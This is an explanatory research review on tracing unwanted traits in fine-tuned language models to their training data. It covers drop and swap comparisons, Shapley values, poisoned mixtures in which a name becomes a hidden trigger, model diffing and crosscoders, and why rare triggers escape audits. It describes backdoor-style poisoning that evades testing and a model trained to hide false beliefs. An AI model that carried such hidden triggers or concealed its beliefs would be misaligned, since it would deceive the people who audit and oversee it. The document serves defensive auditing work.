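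They also cut off the official Olmo 3 model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the starting model continue them. The starting model showed most of the behaviours by itself, but it did not validate feelings or refuse. SFT therefore seems to have taught the student to validate feelings, even though deleting examples did not stop the behaviour. A trait that a student learned in SFT can still be hard to filter out.

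The model before midtraining needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked a little better from this starting point, especially for validated feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the full student's behaviour. These differences fit the idea that midtraining supplied part of the character. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because students that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants in general.

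The midtraining data complicates an audit of QwQ, which also wrote many of the completions in the Olmo 3 SFT data. If a developer drops those completions and sees no change, the result may clear the SFT examples but not QwQ, because both students had already trained on 1.87 billion tokens of its reasoning during midtraining. The coding experiment leaves a similar gap because QwQ also wrote answers to the coding prompts, so the student may have picked up its general character from QwQ's code instead of from midtraining. Rosser and Lee did not vary the generator. Having an unrelated model answer the same coding prompts would help separate the two explanations.

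The developer can guard against this problem by testing the starting model before any SFT, with an opening that puts it in the role of an assistant. If the model already shows the trait, a drop comparison gives little evidence of where the trait came from. A swap may be more informative, since replacing completions can suppress a trait that survives when the developer drops the same prompts, as happened with Gemini's date confusion.

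### How far the study reaches

One reader of the post thought its title was too broad, and the reply agreed that the results do not cover filtering pretraining data. Another pointed out that much of Olmo's midtraining data resembles its SFT data, so a run that starts after midtraining starts after something close to SFT. According to the reply, this was why the post included runs without midtraining.

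A third reader suggested that the features that evoke a persona are spread throughout the text in ways nobody can interpret, which would explain why filters miss them. A more cautious reply was that in a related experiment, where a preference survived heavy filtering, an expert on the subject might have noticed that every example slightly favoured it.

A reader has also challenged one of the results. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markings from training examples and found that the student used bold type as often as before. The reader repeated the test with the help of an AI model and found that removing the markings from the right examples did reduce the student's use of bold type. The reader believed that the original test had changed only coding examples. In the reader's version, the starting model already used bold type in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original. Different test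 questions may explain this difference, and the reader warned that the quick replication could contain mistakes. The bold-type result is therefore best treated as unsettled.

The main finding is more secure, because several methods and the narrow training runs support it. But the experiment could easily have missed small effects of filtering. It used one small model, LoRA, 1% of the SFT data and only 100 questions per behaviour. If a grader marked each answer as showing the behaviour or not, and both students showed it about half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would be about 14 points either way, even without counting variation between training runs.

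### When other sources supply the trait

Suppose a dataset contains completions by two suspect generators, $X$ and $Y$, and text from either one is enough to raise the rate of a trait in the student from 2% to 30%. With both in the data, the rate is also 30%. If the developer removes only $X$ or only $Y$, the rate stays at 30%, so each generator appears harmless, but removing both would lower the rate to 2%.

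*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) proves a simple version of this for single examples. It sorts the data into groups and assumes the model handles a group correctly if at least one example from it remains. If every group has two or more examples, each example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero.

A different measure avoids the problem by averaging over combinations. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, borrowed it from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. The value of a source is the average change it causes when added to each possible subset of the other sources, with every subset size given equal weight. For two sources, this is

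$$\phi_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[B(X) - B(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[B(X \cup Y) - B(Y)\big].$$

In the example, it comes to half of 28 plus half of 0, or 14 points. Generator $Y$ also gets 14 points, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 28.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the measure to whole sources as well as single examples. They valued each of 22 British health centres by how much its records improved the prediction of three cancers. One centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, perhaps because age, the best predictor elsewhere, did not separate its healthy patients from its sick ones. They measured accuracy, but the same formula works for the rate of a trait.

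The measure requires training a student on every combination of sources. With two generators, there are four training sets, counting the empty one, and with ten there are 1,024. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the average by adding sources in random orders, which still requires a lot of retraining.

### Data that acts only in a mixture

Some data appears harmless when a developer tests it alone but has a strong effect when combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a benign trait, answering in German. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only well-formed lists, so the 5,000 completions contained no German words. They call these examples poisoned because the model that generated them had the trait. The clean examples were similar lists that the same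 model wrote, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the name Michael became a trigger: the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and continued to answer in English otherwise.

The additional training was not the cause. Students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as those trained on the full mixture, still gave no German answers. Students trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists gave German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also produced no German answers, so the content of the clean data mattered. The name mattered too, since removing it from all the examples eliminated the effect. A second model,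 Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% to 98.7%.

This complicates the use of dose-response curves. When the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, students gave no German answers when none or all of the lists were poisoned. The rate peaked at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. A developer who expected the effect to grow with the dose would start by testing the suspect data alone, see no German answers, and stop. The exact height of the peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same share.

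Clarke and colleagues also found the effect without any generator. In one experiment, they trained models on bird names from an 1838 book, using outdated names in the poisoned examples and current ones in the clean examples. With the clean examples added, the students often answered questions from Michael as if they were living in the nineteenth century. The effect was smaller in an experiment with misaligned behaviour, where the rate rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

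### A regression model of the effect

Every poisoned list has two features that could explain the German trait: the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. If the student links the trait to the task, the trait is invisible, because lists of digits look the same in any language and ordinary questions don't involve the task. In the clean lists, the task occurs without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation.

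Clarke and colleagues turn this into a ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalizes large changes. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned data, $t$ the part the student links to the task, and $g$ the part it links to the trigger. The student minimises

$$n_p(\theta - t - g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, and $n_c$ the number of clean ones;
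- $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task without the trigger);
- $a$ is the penalty for linking the trait to the task, and $c$ the penalty for linking it to the trigger. Each has the same effect as that many examples without the trait.

The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task shapes the entire prompt and answer, while the trigger is a single name, so a small change to the student is enough to link the trait to the task.

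At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $t$ and $g$ are zero, which gives

$$c\,g = (a + q\,n_c)\,t = n_p(\theta - t - g).$$

So $t$ is $g$ times $c/(a + q\,n_c)$, and the part of the trait that the student fails to learn, $\theta - t - g$, is $g$ times $c/n_p$. These two parts and $g$ add up to $\theta$. The share of the trait that the student links to the trigger, $L = g/\theta$, is therefore

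$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$, $n_p = 5{,}000$, $q = 1$ and no clean data, the formula gives $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 3%. The student links about 96% of the trait to the task, where nobody can see it. Adding 100,000 clean examples cuts the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to about 76%. More clean data could raise it only to 77%, the limit set by the number of poisoned examples. If the added data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 3%.

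The 76% does not predict the experiment's 72.0%, because $L$ measures a share of the trait rather than a rate of German answers, and the team chose $a$ and $c$ for illustration. The evidence for the model is that it reproduces the overall pattern, including the failure of unrelated data and the fall at both ends of the dose-response curve. The students' internal activity also gives it some support. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, this activity had moved slightly in the direction that corresponds to German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In a student trained on the mixture, it moved about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all in that direction when the prompt named someone else.

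Some of the model's predictions are wrong. With $q = 1$, the effect should be strongest when half the lists are poisoned, but the two sets of runs peaked at 30% and 35%. The model also implies that poisoned data can't teach the trait to any real extent without clean data, but enough poisoned lists did teach it to Gemma.

The experiments used deliberately poisoned data and, apart from a tiny image classifier, only two small language models, nearly always trained with LoRA. Nobody has shown that the effect arises by accident in a real instruction dataset. Still, the results show that a developer cannot always judge a dataset by training on it alone.

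### The two-by-two design

To find out whether the effect of the suspect data depends on the rest, a developer can measure it twice. Added to $D$, the suspect data $S$ changes the rate by $B(D \cup S) - B(D)$. Alone, it changes the starting model's rate by $B(S) - B(\varnothing)$. If the other data makes no difference, the two changes are equal. The gap between them is the interaction:

$$I = B(D \cup S) - B(D) - B(S) + B(\varnothing).$$

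Calculating the interaction between the two datasets requires four measurements: one for each dataset alone, one for both together, and one for the starting model. In the German experiment, the rate of German answers to questions mentioning Michael is 0% after training on clean lists alone, 0% on poisoned lists alone, and 72.0% on the mixture. If the starting model never answers these questions in German, the interaction is 72 points, the entire effect.

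The following invented rates show how the design separates different explanations.

| Situation | Starting model | $D$ alone | $S$ alone | $D$ and $S$ | Effect of dropping $S$ from the mix | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ is harmless | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Starting model has the trait | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Either source supplies it | 2% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | −28 |
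| Only the mixture produces it | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | −28 | +28 |

An ordinary drop comparison gives the same null result in the top three rows. The starting model's rate shows whether the trait was already there, and a negative interaction shows that either source is enough on its own. In the last row, the drop comparison detects the effect but a test of $S$ alone does not.

The earlier example of agreeing with false claims also has an interaction. The suspect data raised agreement by 11 points when used alone but by only 5 in the mixture, so $I = 5 - 11 = -6$ points. Part of this gap may come from training length, since the suspect-only student took 400 steps and the full student took 2,000. The developer should therefore repeat the suspect-only run with more steps, as Clarke and colleagues did.

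Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects. With $n$ independent runs of each of the three trained students, the variance of $I$ is $3\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for a drop comparison. At the noise level of the Greek study, detecting an interaction of 6.3 points would take 48 runs in total (16 of each student), compared with 22 for a simple effect of that size. Rates near 0% or 100% can create a misleading interaction. If each source alone raises a habit to 95%, the two together can raise it by at most 5 more points.

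The Shapley value uses the same four rates as the interaction, but it averages the two changes instead of subtracting one from the other. In the German experiment, it assigns 36 points to the poisoned lists and 36 to the clean ones. This split is fair because neither set produces the effect alone, but it is poor evidence of which generator had the trait. A developer should look at all four rates before deciding which generator is responsible.

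### How common are interactions?

The best evidence on ordinary instruction data concerns abilities, not traits. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, turned one set of neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, such as definitions, multi-step questions, and critiques of a study's methods. They fine-tuned models on many mixtures of 6,000 examples, always leaving out the type they were testing.

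Adding up a fixed effect for each source explained 77%, 75% and 56% of the variation in students' accuracy between mixtures in three settings. Including a separate term for each of the 21 pairs of sources raised the first two figures to 84% and 85% but lowered the third to 52%, probably because that setting had too little data to estimate so many terms. Sources did interact, but usually only modestly, so measuring them separately gave a reasonable first estimate of their effects. This is reassuring for audits, though a trait tied to a trigger may behave very differently from accuracy on exercises.

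A null result can also occur when the effects of different sources cancel out. The largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, answered 20% of the multi-step questions correctly before fine-tuning and 22% after training on all seven other types of exercise. When Siboni and Rostami left out the criticism exercises and two other types, accuracy rose to 34%. The criticisms had hidden the benefit of the rest. Similarly, a generator that teaches students to correct false claims could hide the effect of another that teaches them to agree. The tendency to agree would then appear if the developer removed the first generator for an unrelated reason.

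### Clearing several generators

Suppose a developer tests four suspect generators one at a time, comparing a student trained on the full dataset with four others, each trained without one generator's data. This will find any generator that is necessary for the trait, but will miss any whose contribution another can replace. Four null results therefore do not show that the generators are harmless as a group.

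The remedy that needs the least extra computation is to train one more student without data from any of the four generators. If the trait disappears, at least one of them contributes to it, whatever the separate tests showed. The developer can then add back one generator's data at a time, leaving out the other three, to find any generator that produces the trait by itself. For four generators, the plan takes ten training sets: the full one, one without any of the four, four with one generator missing and four with only one present. Testing every combination would take 16. With ten generators, the plan takes 22 training sets, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

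All these comparisons work better as swaps, with every student training on the same prompts for the same number of steps, because the size of a mixture can be misleading. Siboni and Rostami prove that an experiment like theirs cannot separate the effect of having more sources from the average effect of the sources.

The plan can still fail to identify which generators are responsible. If the trait requires data from both $W$ and $X$, or from both $Y$ and $Z$, then no single generator is necessary or sufficient. Only the student trained without any of the suspects' data shows that something is wrong, and the developer has to test pairs of generators to find the cause.

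A null result also applies only to the mixture that the developer tested. Clarke and colleagues describe a realistic case where this matters. Developers sometimes train one student on the output of several specialist models, such as one for medicine, one for law and one for programming. If the medical model has an unwanted trait, the subject of medicine can act as the trigger, because the other models provide clean answers on other subjects. A developer who tested the medical data alone might see nothing, then later find the trait in the finished model, but only in its answers about medicine. It might help to remove features that reveal the source, such as a generator's own templates or tags, before mixing the data, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this. Until someone does, the developer should repeat the comparison whenever new data resembles the suspect data in task and format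 but comes from a different generator.

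## Can the comparison find a trait nobody thought to test for?

A developer who compares sibling students with a fixed list of tests learns only about the traits on the list. Counting refusals, for example, will not reveal that one student has started to recommend risky investments. In model diffing, the developer first looks for any systematic difference between two models and then works out what it is. This can find traits that nobody listed, provided that the chosen prompts bring them out or that the traits detectably change the models' probabilities or internal activity.

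### From paired answers to hypotheses

The simplest kind of model diffing needs only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the following procedure:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, which come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model reads the two answers and lists how they differ.
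3. A clustering program groups similar differences from different prompts.
4. A language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The hypothesis names whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the group.
5. A judge model checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

For each new prompt $i$, the judge's verdict $J_i$ is 1 if the behaviour appears more in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it appears more in the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis doesn't apply. With $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis $h$ are

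$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}.$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how often the hypothesis then identifies the right model. A single score, such as correct verdicts minus wrong ones, would mix the two. For example, a hypothesis that is right on 17 of the 500 prompts and never wrong would score 17, and so would one that is right on 258 and wrong on 241. The first result would almost never happen by chance, but the second easily could.

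An unusual training run could still have caused a difference that appears on the new prompts, so the developer has to confirm each important hypothesis on newly trained students. Running the whole procedure on a placebo pair shows how many hypotheses it produces when there is nothing to find.

### What it finds and what it misses

Kempf and colleagues first tried the procedure on a Qwen model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. One hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency (17 of the 500 prompts). A developer who sorted hypotheses by frequency might have overlooked it, though it was the most important one. The procedure also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

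In the second, harder test, a Gemma model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues compared it with the original using the procedure above and a second method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. A third model read both models' answers, and the method looked for features that were active more often on one set than on the other. Neither method found the assumption. Both detected shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. On a closer look, the team found that few WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those.

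The choice of prompts matters just as much in a similar procedure from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026). The procedure groups prompts by subject and forms one hypothesis for each group, usually from 20 pairs of answers. A judge then scores new answers without being told which model wrote them, and a hypothesis passes only if the scores separate the two models. To test the procedure, the team instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. For every persona, at least one hypothesis described it correctly in each of four runs, even though the team left out the prompts written to test that persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona. Explicit instructions probably produce clearer differences than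 most inherited traits would.

They also tested a Llama model after other researchers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. On prompts that asked the models to complete sentences about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate completions. A developer who had used only the first set of prompts would have missed this difference.

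The procedure found side effects that a fixed test missed. After ten small edits to another Llama model's factual knowledge, its scores on a yes-or-no personality test barely changed, but its longer answers often strayed to the subject of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. Some of the edits had involved related facts, including the capital of Albania.

### Why siblings are an easier case

Most of these experiments compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model, so the differences include every effect of fine-tuning. Pope and colleagues, for instance, found that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning was more likely than its starting model to reject harm and support human oversight. They suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's alignment training may have passed to the Llama model. But the starting model apparently had not been trained as an assistant, so another generator's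 answers might have had the same effect. Training the same starting model on a reference generator's answers would help settle the question.

Sibling students go through the same fine-tuning, so its common side effects should mostly cancel out. In the Gemma example, shorter and poorer answers would no longer take up much of the list if both siblings gave them. This doesn't work for unrelated models, which differ in pretraining, prompts and recipe all at once, so it is hard to tell what caused even a well-established difference.

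Swap comparisons can still produce many uninteresting hypotheses, because the outputs of two generators usually differ in length and formatting. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, and a developer could use such ratings to decide which hypotheses to read first.

The comparison will miss some traits. If a behaviour shows up on one prompt in a thousand, the discovery set will contain about one example, too few to form a group. If the behaviour needs a trigger that none of the prompts contain, there will be no examples. Developers can make some rare behaviours more common by amplifying the difference between the two models' predictions. A trait that both students share will also stay hidden, as in any sibling comparison.

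### Comparing the models' probabilities

Two models can give the same answer but differ in how likely they were to give another. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) found contexts, such as certain kinds of formatting and sentence structure, in which one model predicted words better than another even though their average performance was nearly identical.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used such differences to work out what a model had learned. At each point in a text, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. For token $v$ after text $x$, the effect of fine-tuning is

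$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{start}}(x).$$

With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. It then lists the tokens it recorded most often. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even where the text is unrelated to baking.

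Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models (which score answers during training) and then to hide those beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, they included "chocolate", and one claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. With Spanish or multilingual text instead, the top tokens included colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

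This is impressive for a method that doesn't involve asking the model about its beliefs, but the one-third figure overstates how informative the method is, because the team matched tokens to a list of claims it already had. An auditor who saw "chocolate", "math" and "population" without that list would have a starting point for questions but not a description of the trait.

The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which sibling models do. A developer could therefore subtract the sibling's scores instead of the starting model's, and the words that both students had learned to favour would mostly cancel out.

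### Comparing internal features

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It reads both models' internal activity on the same text, describes it with a small number of active features, and uses those features to reconstruct each model's activity. Feature $i$ contributes a vector $d_i^A$ to the reconstruction of model $A$ and $d_i^B$ to that of model $B$. The relative size

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

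is about 0.5 for a feature the models share and close to 1 for one found only in $A$. Researchers can then steer a model by adding or subtracting the feature's vector, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied this to models from different families in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserving some features for each model to make differences easier to find. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, a subject the model otherwise refused to discuss, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Adding the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and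 jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features. The copyright feature was a surprise, so it is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. They recommend the method for preliminary screening, because most features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the crosscoder's training. All five crosscoders found the Communist Party feature, but only four found the American one.

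They make no claim about where the features came from. A sibling comparison could help, since the students differ only in the suspect data, but crosscoders struggle with such closely related models. In preliminary tests comparing starting models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating the differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes one reason for false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing concept, and methods of this kind cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

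Small changes are also easy to miss. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activity accurately using few features, so it mostly uses them for the large part of that activity that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models, which only features outside the shared set can reduce. For each of ten fine-tuned models with known changes, this method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour, while the best earlier crosscoder did so for six.

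One of the ten was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from number lists. The feature responded both to cats and to similar number patterns. Subtracting it made the model say it had no favourite animal, but steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Adding the feature to the original model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so a developer might have recognised an effect on animal preferences without being able to tell which animal the model preferred.

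Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model and found no features that stood out. This check is useful, but it is easier to pass than a comparison of a placebo pair, whose students are not identical.

### The student's trait may not be the generator's

Knowing the generator's trait doesn't always tell a developer what to look for in the student. Zhao and Zhong measured how training on text from a generator with one preference changed a student's liking for other things. For a generator that prefers $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they calculated

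$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_z(z' \mid q)}{p_0(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

where $p_z$ is the student's probability of giving that answer to question $q$, $p_0$ is the starting model's, and the average is over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" They did this for sets of 30 colours, animals or cities, with generators writing numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, mathematical solutions or code.

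In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the one the generator favoured. In 508 of those cases, at least one such answer belonged to the same group as the favoured answer, such as colours of a similar hue. For example, a generator that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". The favoured answer still ranked first in about 25% of cases, compared with the 3% expected if the 30 answers had ranked at random.

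A test for the exact trait can therefore miss a large change. In one experiment, the generator's trait was a love of vermilion. After 50 training steps, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts compared with a control student. By the end, the natural logarithm of the probability was up by 10.89 for red and 6.21 for scarlet, but only 0.16 for vermilion. The probability of "red" had therefore grown more than 50,000-fold, from a very small starting value, while that of "vermilion" had grown by a factor of about 1.2.

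Broad early changes can also be misleading. The untrained model strongly favoured blue, but after 43 training steps blue was less likely in the students of 29 out of 30 generators, whatever colour the generator favoured. The drop was a general effect of training rather than a dislike of blue inherited from the generators.

An audit should therefore test a whole family of related traits and measure every plausible answer. A developer worried about flattery might also measure agreement with false claims, excessive praise and reluctance to correct mistakes. This advice extends the colour results to traits Zhao and Zhong did not study. All their students also had the same starting model as their generator.

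### Recovering an unknown trait from the data

A developer can also look for clues in the suspect data before choosing tests. Hu and colleagues, whose method recovered animal preferences from number lists in 18 of 20 runs, search for a system prompt $s$ that makes the generator's answers as likely as possible. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x,s)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the generator's answer, and $\theta_0$ the weights of the original model. If the original model wrote the answers under a hidden prompt $s^*$, and nobody filtered them, this equals a constant plus the average divergence between the model's answers under $s^*$ and under $s$. The divergence is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so with unlimited data no prompt can do better than the hidden one.

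Finding that prompt is difficult because there are so many possible texts. Hu and colleagues first adjust a set of artificial word vectors to fit the data, then have the model describe them in words. They build up the description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best. An older method that also has the model describe such vectors named the right animal in 17 of 20 runs, but seven methods that search for the text in other ways never did. Some of those seven produced gibberish prompts that fitted the data better than no prompt.

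They also tried the method on preference-training data. From 740,000 existing pairs of answers, they selected 25,000 that would encourage either flattery or misalignment, although the pairs did not visibly concern those traits. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change a student. For almost all five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Randomly chosen pairs almost always gave generic prompts and scores near zero.

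The recovered prompts can contain invented details. One that correctly identified flattery also mentioned being judgmental about carbohydrates. The method may find only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested it only on data designed to carry a hidden trait. The method can also find traits that the student never acquires, so its output is best used to choose which traits to test in the sibling students.

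### Recovering an unknown trait from several students

If the generator wrote data for several different tasks, a developer can look for something that its students have in common. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, train a separate student on each task, all from the same starting model. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from training on task $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ the matrix that describes how the changes vary between tasks. They estimate the direction of the trait as

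$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}.$$

If directions vary independently, multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait changes the weights by an average of 1 unit with a variance of 0.01, while a skill changes them by an average of 5 units with a variance of 4. The skill's average change is larger, but dividing by the variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate comes close to the trait if the trait affects all the tasks much more consistently than any skill does and does not vary along with the skills.

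They tested this with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks that included word lists, reasoning and news summaries. For each student, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing it from the student's weight change eliminated the preference with little loss of skill. To find out what the direction represented, they subtracted more of it than was needed to remove it. At about five to eight times that amount, the student began to mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Subtracting even more made its answers incoherent.

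The researchers measured this by counting mentions of an animal they already knew to look for, which is easier than noticing an unknown trait in a stream of damaged text. The formula also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. In an ordinary dataset, a generator's most consistent feature might be its formatting. Egan and colleagues therefore treat the result as something to inspect. They used only one model, trained with LoRA, and did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions.

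## Why does it miss behaviour that needs a trigger?

A trigger is a feature of the prompt that must be present for a learned behaviour to appear. Two sibling students can differ completely on prompts that contain the trigger and behave identically on all others. If none of the developer's test prompts contain the trigger, the comparison will show no difference.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

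Let $p$ be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and $e$ the difference between the students on those prompts. If the students behave alike everywhere else, the expected difference over the whole test is

$$p \times e.$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and on those prompts the suspect data raises the rate of harmful answers by 90 percentage points. The expected difference across all prompts is then $0.0001 \times 90 = 0.009$ percentage points.

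Most tests of ordinary size would not include the trigger at all. The chance that $n$ random prompts all lack it is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of including it at least once requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

or about 30,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is less than 10%.

A developer could easily dismiss one triggered answer as a fluke. If the sibling never gives a harmful answer, the other student must give about six to pass a conventional significance test. A 90% chance of getting that many takes roughly 100,000 prompts. If both students give harmful answers 3% of the time even without the trigger, detecting an extra 0.009 percentage points takes about 75 million prompts per student. Yet a model that answers a million such prompts a day would encounter the trigger about 100 times and misbehave about 90 of those times.

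Training more students doesn't solve the problem. Extra seeds average out training noise, which brings the measured difference closer to the true difference on the chosen prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the true difference is zero, so extra seeds only bring the measurement closer to zero. Even if the test includes the trigger at its natural rate, the noise between runs is far larger than the effect. With a standard deviation of 3 points and an effect of 0.009 points, the formula for the number of runs gives $2 \times (3.24 \times 3/0.009)^2$, or about 2.3 million runs per student. If every test prompt contained the trigger, one run of each student and a few dozen prompts would be enough to see a 90-point gap.

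Forecasts of how often a model will fail in use can be wrong for the same reason. Some methods extrapolate these forecasts from the worst scores in a test set. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, one such method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake, but can predict too few when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails.

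### Planted and accidental triggers

An attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type, so random test prompts will almost never contain it. Accidental triggers come from how developers assemble datasets. For example, if one generator answered all the prompts in a certain template, the student may link that generator's traits to the template, just as it could link a medical model's traits to medicine.

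Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found accidental triggers in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model sometimes responds to similarly formal prompts with code that nobody asked for. In one mathematics dataset, about 65% of the answers use a Python algebra library, and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. Tülu 3 has no way to run Python, so it can invent the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

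In another case, the model learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims phrased as questions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining without these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims in the same format, reduced the false denials.

These experiments varied the datasets, not the generators. But developers often use a different generator for each dataset, so a feature that marks a dataset can also mark its generator.

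### When the system prompt changes

Even a system prompt can act as a trigger. The clearest evidence comes from Nief and colleagues, who trained Qwen students on number lists from a generator with a preference for wolves and varied the system prompt in training and testing. One prompt identified the student as Qwen, another as ChatGPT, and a third was empty. The table shows how often the students named the wolf as their favourite animal, with the size of the LoRA matrices held fixed.

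| Prompt in training | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97.9% | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Empty | 18.0% | 19.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | 18.8% | 12.9% | 20.8% |

In each column, the student trained with the matching prompt named the wolf most often. An auditor who tested the ChatGPT-trained student with an empty prompt would see it name the wolf 13.0% of the time, close to the untrained model's 8.9%, and miss a preference that appears in nearly every answer under the matching prompt.

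The table also shows why the developer should compare siblings under the same prompt. The student trained with an empty prompt scored only 1.6% under the Qwen prompt, so the prompt itself probably discourages answering with wolves. The 0.9% in the last column therefore doesn't show that training taught the student to dislike them.

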